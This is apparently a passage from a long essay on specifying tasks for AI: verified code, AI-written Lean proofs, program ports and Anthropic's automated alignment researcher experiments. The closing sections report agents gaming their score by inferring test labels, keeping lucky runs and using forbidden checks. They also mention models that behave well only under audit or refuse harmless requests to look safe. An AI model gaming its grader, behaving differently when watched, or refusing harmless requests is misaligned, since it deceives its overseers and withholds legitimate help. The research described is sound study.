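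This kind of postcondition covers only the inputs that the program actually receives. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, cover every permitted input. The specification lists conditions on the input after "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". The verifier turns the program and these conditions into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to show that no permitted input leads to a forbidden result. Loops usually need extra hints, such as invariants, which a language model can also write. If the proof fails, the model gets an error message and can try again.

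### The common elements of two lists

One of the Dafny specifications examined by Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, was for a program that finds the elements two lists share. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer is 4 and 5. GPT-4 had written two conditions:

- For every x, if x is in the result, then x is in both lists.
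- No two elements of the result are equal.

Expert reviewers had given this specification their highest rating, "strong". But an empty list satisfies it, as Lahiri later pointed out, because an empty list contains no element that could break either condition. A program that always returns nothing would pass verification, much like the division program that always returned a quotient of zero. The repair is to make the first condition work in both directions:

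- For every x, x is in the result if and only if x is in both lists.

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct result, and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. A specification with both properties would solve the specification problem for its task. GPT-4's specification was sound but incomplete. If it had also required the result to be in increasing order, it would have been unsound for a user who doesn't care about the order.

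Nobody can list all the correct results for most tasks, so Lahiri estimates both properties from tests. For soundness, the specification must accept the expected output of every test. For completeness, a tool alters the expected outputs, for example by dropping or inserting an element, and measures how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

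For the two lists above, GPT-4's specification rejects the altered output 6, because 6 is not in both lists, but accepts 4 alone and 5 alone. Its overall score was 0.6, meaning it rejected three in five altered outputs. Calculating the score doesn't require a program, so it can be done before anyone has written the code.

The tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection, and it found at least two more "strong" ones that were too weak. One was meant to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so a program that returned a billion would satisfy it for any ordinary list. The tool also exposed mistakes in the tests, including one that gave 25 as the expected cube of 5.

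A high score is still only reliable if the tests cover the right cases. Suppose the number 2 occurs twice in both lists. The repaired specification requires the result to contain it once, but some users would want it twice. If no test has a repeated number, the specification will appear sound for those users even though it rejects the result they want.

### Network formats from standards documents

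Computers on the internet exchange messages in formats defined by standards documents called RFCs, which use ordinary language and diagrams. Mistakes in the programs that read these messages are a leading source of security flaws. Researchers had already built a small language called 3D for describing message formats, and a tool that turns a 3D description into C code and proves that the code accepts exactly the messages the description allows. But writing the descriptions took a lot of work, including 18 months for one suite of formats for Microsoft's products.

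In *3DGen*, Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 agents write descriptions of 20 formats from their RFCs. A solver generated test messages, and Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic, labelled each one as valid or invalid. The agents revised each description until it agreed with all the labels or they ran out of rounds.

The agents succeeded on 9 of the 20 formats, with five attempts at each. They failed on the other 11 because of errors in the labels, where Wireshark had accepted messages that the RFCs rule out. Two of the researchers read the RFCs and corrected the labels by hand, and the agents then had a matching description for every format. Some of these corrections involved a choice about what the user wants. The RFC for the GRE format requires the version number to be zero, but a variant of GRE uses one, which is probably why Wireshark accepts other versions.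 Whether a program should also accept them depends on which messages its owner expects to receive.

Seven of the formats also had descriptions written by human experts. Comparing these with the generated descriptions showed that three of the human ones were wrong. In two other cases, the generated description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a constraint that the human one had. The solver can find a message that one description accepts and the other rejects, so a person can settle a disagreement by judging one message instead of rereading both descriptions. 3DGen therefore reduced the work of specifying, at least for formats with an RFC, where the people who wrote the RFC had already decided most of what the programs should accept.

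### Success at proving and success at specifying

Most benchmarks for verified code give the model a specification and test whether it can write the code or the proof. *P³* (2026) compares seven earlier benchmarks, only two of which also require the model to write a specification. On DafnyBench, models receive finished programs with specifications and only have to restore missing proof hints. The system described in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) solved 92.7% of these tasks, a score that measures proving rather than specification writing.

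Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured the steps separately on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best of their ten models, GPT-5.5, got these results with one attempt per task:

| Task | What the model receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Description | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | Description | 57.16% |
| Write the proof | Specification and program | 13.82% |
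| Write all three | Description | 6.76% |

Proof was the largest obstacle when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the programs correct for every problem in the benchmark. This took 1,325 proofs, with a median cost of $1.20 and a median time of 3.4 minutes. The benchmark supplied the specifications. Asymptotic, the company behind the work, does not yet know how well the result will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

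The agents could revise each proof after an error message, while GPT-5.5 had a single attempt. This difference matters a great deal because, on a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten. An incomplete specification usually makes the proof easier, so the verifier gives the model no error message to prompt a revision. Current models may well write better specifications than GPT-5.5 did, but making proofs easier to produce won't by itself improve the specifications.

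Even a test of specification writing can end up measuring the ability to write proofs. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify 164 short exercises, and the best scored 28.05%. A specification counted only if language models could prove that it accepts the correct outputs in the tests. The best model could prove this for only 30.49% of the specifications that human experts had written for the same exercises. The low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications.

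A high verification rate can be just as misleading. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system for writing verified programs with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For the rest, Dafny checked things like whether the program always halts, but not whether it computes the right answer. The model was following an example in its prompt that also had no postcondition. Most of the programs passed ordinary tests, so they were probably correct, but the verification provided little evidence of that.

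The team's own system requires every part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in translation or in the tests could also explain some of the failures.

### What to check a specification against

If a model writes the specification, the specification itself has to be checked. It could be checked against a second specification, but that one would need checking too, and so on. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) treats a user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept. A computer can't test whether a program belongs to this set because only the user knows what is in it, and a user who can't read code can't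 test it either. The regress stops only at a statement or an example that the user can judge directly.

The program itself is a poor standard for writing a specification, because it may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a request together with a program that might be wrong. Verification against a good specification should fail when the program is wrong. Some generated specifications let wrong programs pass, either because they were too weak or because they copied the program's mistake. Suppose the request is for the largest number in a list, but the program ignores the last number. A model that reads the program may write a specification that also ignores the last number, and verification will succeed. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this problem.

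Another option is to have two models formalise the same text and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, did this with the numerical entry requirements of 96 clinical trials, such as age limits. In an early version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, so they had almost no opportunity to disagree, and verification succeeded at once for 50 of 52 documents. When each model read the text separately, two copies of the same model agreed on 59% of the documents, and the strongest pair in the study agreed on 34%. Part of the disagreement came from the prompts, which told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors meant.

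Disagreement between models helps a person decide what to check. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because two models trained on similar text are likely to have similar priors. Both may assume, for example, that "remove duplicates" means keeping one copy of each number.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Despite the regress, delegating the specification could save a lot of time, because a user might make the final judgement in seconds, while an expert would have needed days to write the specification. In one exercise, TiCoder's users were better at recognising the right answer than at supplying it.

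A specification is easiest to judge when it is short and uses the user's own concepts. Councilman and colleagues built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. The user confirms a formal query that reads much like English, and Astrogator checks generated code against it. On 21 tasks, it verified 83% of the correct programs and caught 92% of the incorrect ones. Users don't need to spot, for instance, that a program uses a software package name that exists on one version of Linux but not on another.

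These rates measure how well Astrogator compares code with the query, not how well users judge the query. A request to create a file at a certain location doesn't specify who owns the file or who may read it. A faithful query may omit these details too, and a user who hasn't thought about permissions will probably approve the query.

Reading a specification instead of the code saves little when the specification is long. In VeriContest, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program 33, and the reader of a specification has to understand logical notation. When Xie and colleagues ran VeriContest's postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs, they found 60 incomplete ones that had already been through expert review. One of these, for a program that finds the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

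Testing a specification on cases makes it easier to judge because an omission in a formula becomes a visible mistake in an example. Few people would approve an output that gives −9 as a position in a list. Someone who would never notice a missing "only if" can easily say whether 4 is the only common element of the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. A tool can search for such outputs and show the user only the doubtful ones. *MutDafny* (2025) changes the program instead of its outputs, much as Fonseca and colleagues did when they disabled parts of verified systems.

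This approach fails when the tool never generates the case that matters, such as a number that occurs twice in both lists. It also fails when the user can't tell whether an output is right, like the developer who hasn't decided whether an evasive answer counts as honest.

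## Tasks whose specification already exists

People settled the specifications of some tasks long before anyone thought of delegating the work. The clearest examples are in mathematics, where the statement of a theorem fixes what a proof has to establish, and a computer can check the proof if it is written in a formal language. In 2026, AI agents wrote two very long such proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. In software, an existing program can similarly serve as the specification when its owners want it rewritten in another language.

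### Two long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after a reviewer found a gap that took about a year to repair. Formalising a proof means writing out every step that human readers would skip, and mathematicians expected this to take years for Fermat's Last Theorem. One of them, Kevin Buzzard, had a five-year grant to do it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

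Dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work to August 2026. The only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project, so Peng's group gave them a platform that kept a map of the statements still to prove. Anthropic reports that the finished proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

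Nobody had to check whether those intermediate theorems were the right ones, because Lean accepts the final theorem only if every step behind it is valid. A bad choice could waste the agents' time but could not make the final theorem false. People had to validate only the few lines that state Fermat's theorem. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained that statement, and an automatic comparison confirmed that the agents had proved the same one. For someone who wants a checked proof of this theorem, the process comes close to Rich and Waters's self-cleaning oven.

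The second proof was much longer. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one rotation after another always gives one of the 24, and each can be reversed. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and their classification lists all of them, as several infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

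Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups took more human help than formalizing Fermat's theorem. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors and includes the plan they gave the agents at the start. The proof had to depart from the published record in 34 noteworthy places. The most substantial departure concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem was true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof uses a different argument. The agents could repair the published proof because they had a specification separate from it.

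### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Lean's kernel, the program that accepts or rejects each proof, can contain bugs, and AI agents have become good at finding them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports that since October 2026 Lean has come with four additional kernels that can recheck a proof. Claude models wrote one of these under heavy human supervision and proved that whatever it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. It rechecks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. AI can therefore do much of the work of making verification trustworthy, because whether a kernel accepts only valid proofs is itself a precise question.

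A sound kernel will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns users that Lean can't establish whether a statement is the one they intended. Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is to claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b and c and all n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. The statement compiles without errors, and only the attempt to prove it will fail.

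A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose an author writes "some n" where Fermat had "every n":

for all positive a, b, c, there is some n ≥ 3 such that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This is true and takes two lines to prove. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³ is larger than a⁴ + b⁴, and n = 4 works. Lean would accept either this proof or the 13 million lines.

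Mathematicians who know Lean would quickly catch either mistake in so short a statement, but readers who see only that a paper comes with Lean code may not check it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers, and Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

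Some statements are also long. To know what Axiom proved, a person has to read around 5,600 lines of definitions, a little more than seL4's abstract specification. The definitions, which include those of the sporadic groups, come from an AI-generated library. There is about one line of them for every 7,700 lines of the formalisation, so reading them is far less work than reading the proof, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Writing the statement was already a project of its own before AI agents. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a version in Lean that used a special axiom to leave out the proofs.

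Buzzard considers the success of Axiom's proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A successful proof does rule out some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But a proof can succeed even if the list includes too much. If the definition of one family were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be true but nearly worthless.

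Independent facts about the groups can expose that kind of error. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the families and 15 of the sporadic groups and proves their sizes and other known properties. Two of the families contain different groups of equal size, so Höhn also counts certain classes of elements to tell them apart. If agents could prove that Axiom's definitions describe the same groups, people would have much less to check by reading.

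### A million-dollar question with four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. The official description, Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

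| Statement | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | A smooth solution exists for every smooth start |
| B | Repeating | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force the solver chooses | For some start and force, no smooth solution exists |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force the solver chooses | The same |

A and C could both have been true, because fluids might never blow up by themselves and still do so under a carefully chosen force. A proof of C therefore wins the prize without settling what happens when no force acts. Fefferman offered four versions to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

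OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how researchers gave the problem's statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of C and D, and another model spent 17 hours writing it in Lean. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and its energy stays finite while a shrinking, stretching vortex speeds up without limit. Some terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth rather than becoming infinite.

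Reactions differed over whether the prize was meant for this. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, in *Scientific American*, described the route through an outside force as a "controversial loophole". Fefferman was "thrilled that the problem was solved", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). In the same article, he explains that mathematicians prefer a blowup without walls around the fluid because the fluid then produces the singularity alone, whereas a singularity in a walled fluid may come from the fluid's interaction with the wall. That reasoning seems to favour a blowup without an outside force too.

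Ten weeks later, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also proved that one, with heavy use of AI. Their result shows that the answer to the question behind A and B is no. It is also a breakdown of the kind in C and D, since a force of zero is smooth. Anyone who wanted only this result could have specified it by adding "with zero force" to C. The official wording deliberately left the choice open, so the September proof is a poor example of reward hacking, even if some readers had hoped for something else.

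The prize statement originally omitted a condition by accident. Its errata add that in the repeating versions the pressure must repeat too. Otherwise, a pressure that fell steadily in one direction could push the whole fluid along even with no outside force. Experts would probably have assumed the condition anyway, but a formal version has to include it.

### The proof as a proxy

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) discussed related work by Alpöge and Buckmaster in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, and wrote that solving such problems is "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical understanding. Some days earlier, Tao (2026) had explained that the Navier–Stokes question matters little for practical uses such as weather forecasting, and warned that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.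 On this view, the prize statement was a proxy for mathematical understanding from the start.

The problem statement was a good proxy for understanding while people had to find proofs themselves. Someone who could prove blowup almost certainly understood a great deal about fluids that nobody had understood before, and could explain it to others. But the statement doesn't require an explanation, so agents can meet it without producing one that a person can follow.

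Three results from November 2026 have complete Lean proofs, but Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked them by how well people had digested them. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The general strategy of the unforced Navier–Stokes proof was clear, but the paper still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge's AI-generated proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, existed only as an enormous body of Lean code. All three proofs met their specifications equally well, but people had learned very different amounts from them.

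Some of the human effort has therefore gone into rewriting the proofs. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated Euler proof "the most horrendous I have ever read". It had passed Lean's check by 22 August, and more than two weeks later the two mathematicians were still making their AI-generated proofs readable. AI can help with this too. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* includes a physical description of the vortex and an 18-page outline of the proof. But Lean can't check whether an outline gives a reader insight, so somebody has to read it.

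People who wanted only to know whether the theorem is true have lost nothing. Cryptographers, for example, sometimes prove that a system is secure provided that some conjecture holds, and they can use a proof of that conjecture even if no one can explain it. How far delegation solved the problem therefore depends on whether a person wanted to know that the theorem is true or to understand why.

### Moving a program to another language

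Formalising a known proof is like porting a program, which means rewriting it in another language. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, was about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reported in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude ported it to Rust in 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), by the newsletter Engineer's Codex, adds that one engineer did most of the work with a team's backing. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

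An old program is an unusually complete specification. A request to remove duplicates can mean two things, but an agent can run the old program to see which one it does. The program also provides the expected output for any input the agent tries, whereas a spreadsheet user would tire of giving examples after two or three. Bun's tests are largely JavaScript and TypeScript programs that Bun runs, so they work on the Rust version without translation.

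People could hardly have checked the new code by reading it, since the port took 11 days and one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 134 eight-hour days to read all 535,000 lines. Confidence in the port therefore has to come mostly from tests and comparisons, which don't cover several things the owners probably care about.

When an agent ports a program, the old program is the specification, including its bugs. In Axiom's project, Lean exposed errors in the published argument because the theorem was a separate standard to check it against. A port has no separate standard, so an agent that reproduces a bug has met the specification. Reproducing the bug is sometimes right, because other programs may depend on the faulty behaviour. Only someone who knows how people use the program can decide which bugs to keep.

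Owners also port a program because they want something the old version lacks, and the old tests don't check for it. A common reason for choosing Rust is that its compiler rejects many memory errors that other languages allow. However, programmers can mark parts of a program as "unsafe", which lifts some of these checks. A line-by-line translation full of unsafe code could pass every old test and still bring little of the benefit. The tests also don't check whether the owners' engineers can understand and change the new code, which mattered a great deal to the maintainers in METR's study.

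Even comparing the old and new versions is less exact for software like GitHub's, because an agent's behaviour depends partly on a language model, which can give different responses to the same request. A difference between the versions may come from the port or from chance, and someone has to decide how much variation is acceptable.

Formal proof can make a port more trustworthy, though again only for what the theorem covers. In one project from de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean, passed the library's test suite and proved this theorem for data smaller than a gigabyte:

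decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem excludes an important class of bugs, since no file within the limit can come back damaged. But a program whose "compress" and "decompress" both return the data unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller or readable by other programs. The old test suite can check some of this, so using both is better than using either alone.

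### How much AI research is like this?

Parts of AI development closely resemble a software port. A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on a graphics chip. An agent that optimises a kernel has to make it run faster while producing the same results, apart from small rounding differences. Similarly, a faster training method has to reach the same error on text the model has not seen, with less computing. These are outcome-gradable tasks, meaning that a computer can score the result without a person judging each answer.

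The specifications for these tasks have gaps too, but engineers can close many of them. An agent might speed up a GPU kernel by storing the answers for the test inputs, and the engineers can prevent this by drawing new inputs at random for every test. They also have to decide how much rounding error to allow, and they can measure its effect on a whole model to do so. When the task is to speed up training, the gap is more expensive to close. Suppose an agent halves the training time of a small model, but the developer wants to train one a hundred times larger. The method may not work at that size, and the only sure way to find out is to train the large model.

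There is no comparable test for choosing what to work on. OpenAI's researchers decided to try the open Millennium problems and a few others, and when the agents solved one version of the Euler problem, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. It was a good decision, but they had no test for it when they made it. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many have said of chess and Go. The rules of chess define winning, but mathematicians also have to decide which statements are worth proving.

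Much AI research lies between optimising a GPU kernel and choosing a goal. When developers port a program, the old version can serve as the specification because the new one is supposed to behave the same way, but researchers usually want a system that behaves differently from the one they have. A developer who retrains a model to be more honest can compare it with the old model to check that it still writes code as well, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the new model should be allowed to dodge a question.

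## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

A developer who wants a more honest model can choose benchmarks and ask for higher scores, which makes the task gradable by its outcome. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments that tested how much research AI agents can do on tasks graded this way. The agents, called automated alignment researchers, worked on the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. People designed the scores, and the agents looked for ways to raise them.

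### Learning from a weaker teacher

The first experiment, published in April, was about training AI systems that are more capable than the people training them. People will sometimes mark such a system's wrong answers as right, and the system will learn from those mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) proposed studying this problem with two language models. A weak model stands in for the people by labeling a set of examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels.

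The strong model might simply copy its teacher's mistakes. But it may have picked up most of the right answers in its earlier training, and then even unreliable labels can show it what the task is. Burns and colleagues measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the weak model's accuracy, "result" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 79.4% with the weak model's labels. The PGR is then 19.4 / 20, or 0.97. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the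 gap on language tasks.

Researchers need correct labels to calculate the PGR. They have these labels in an experiment but would not have them for a system whose work nobody can judge. Burns and colleagues mention other differences. Weak models may make different kinds of mistakes from people, and a model trained on human writing has already seen human-level answers, which may make those answers easier to elicit than superhuman ones. A high PGR is therefore only a proxy for the ability to supervise a more capable system.

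### Nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The strong model was about eight times the size of the weak one, and both were small enough to train in under two hours. The team removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the PGR each time. They also shared findings and code with each other.

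Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The two efforts were far from equal. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for a week. They also started with the researchers' code for the published methods. Because they could check every attempt against the test questions, some of their best score may be luck. But an agent-hour cost about $22, so someone who wanted a high PGR would still have done better to pay for the agents.

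One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, combines the strong model's estimate of which response is better (the prior) with the weak model's label (the evidence). Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, and the weak model, which is right 60% of the time, chooses B. The weights are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for B, so A still has a 73% chance of being better. The method trains the strong model on these corrected labels, uses the improved model to correct them again, and repeats. It also estimates how the weak model's reliability varies across examples.

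The researchers then tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 on judging code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the weak teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, describes this as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. But according to the full report by Wen and colleagues, it was a different method, with a PGR of 0.78. The team suspects it read Sonnet 4's initial opinions too crudely.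 The trial is therefore weak evidence about how the best method would do at that scale. Still, the agents had optimised only a score for two particular small models, and that score did not reward methods for working on others.

### Shortcuts nobody predicted

Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making the tasks hard to game. In the coding task, for instance, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. The agents nevertheless found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

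- In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so a method could choose it and ignore the weak teacher.
- In coding, the agents could sort solutions by which language model had probably written them, and some models were right more often than others.
- The agents could also run the code and see whether it worked.
- They could train many versions of a model, keep the luckiest one, and use it to train the next.
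- They could work out some of the test labels from the way the score changed.

When the researchers closed one gap, the agents found another. Capping submissions prevented the last two shortcuts only when the cap was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The team disqualified the results it caught relying on shortcuts. It used only the chat task for the main search because the agents had found too many ways to solve the other two tasks without the weak teacher.

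Running a program is normally an excellent way to find out whether it works. It was a shortcut here only because the experiment was meant to represent situations in which nobody has such a check. The PGR leaves out that condition, though a human colleague who understood the purpose of the experiment would probably have known it without being told. Keeping the luckiest of many versions is a more familiar problem, since human researchers sometimes do it too.

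### Ten failures and several benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, describes the second experiment, in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten alignment failures in small models. These included deception, caving in to the user's opinion, obeying harmful requests disguised by a trick (jailbreaks), and following instructions that someone has hidden in a document the model is reading (prompt injection). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each method for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip.

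Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore had to improve on every benchmark.

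The researchers added three checks outside this score. A hidden benchmark tested for the same failure in a different setting. A capability check rejected methods that made the model much worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also ran a behavioural audit with a tool called Petri. In each audit, a Claude model invented a situation that might bring out the failure and talked to the trained model, and a judge rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

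According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all the audits found less of the unwanted behaviour. The success was much broader than in the first experiment, where one of the two methods tried on new tasks failed on code.

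Anthropic's summary also states that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. According to the full paper's appendix, however, all ten final models became worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A developer might well reject a fix with that much loss. The capability check rejects a method only if the loss is too large to be chance, which takes a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 or 300 questions per test. Verification did not fail, since the methods passed the check as written, but the check was looser than what most people would understand by "without losing capability".

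According to the appendix, most of the search past the middle of the agents' ranking may also have improved the score without making the model much safer. For deception, the untrained model had an audit rating of 7.5, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method reduced the rating from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner reduced it to 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they don't treat this as an established result.

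### What happens with a single benchmark

To test whether agents needed several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues ran a team that could see its score on only one benchmark for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The negative figure means the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising a different benchmark. The median agent in each team, ranked by best method, closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on its team's benchmark. But when the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team had not optimised, the average change was close to zero, with one score rising and two falling. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which benchmark will lead to methods that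 work more widely.

A single benchmark leaves the request underspecified, and additional benchmarks rule out many unwanted changes. The main experiment used three benchmarks for prompt injection and three for jailbreaks, and the agents found methods that also worked on the hidden tests.

Adding more benchmarks doesn't help if they all miss the same problem. In two longer runs on larger models, the agents worked on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, with Petri audits as the score. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. On the smaller of the two models, the highest-scoring submission received 48.0 points but failed this check, while the best one that passed received 21.6. Of 73 rejections, 69 were at least partly for excessive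 refusals.

Three other checks closed similar gaps. A model that produces meaningless text seems harmless to a judge, a model that recognises an audit can behave well only during audits, and a model can improve on nine failures by getting worse on the tenth. People could write rules against all of these because they already knew about them, whereas in the first experiment the researchers had to discover the gaps from the agents' shortcuts.

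### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The contributors had up to eight hours for each idea, and Chen's team then implemented and tested it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

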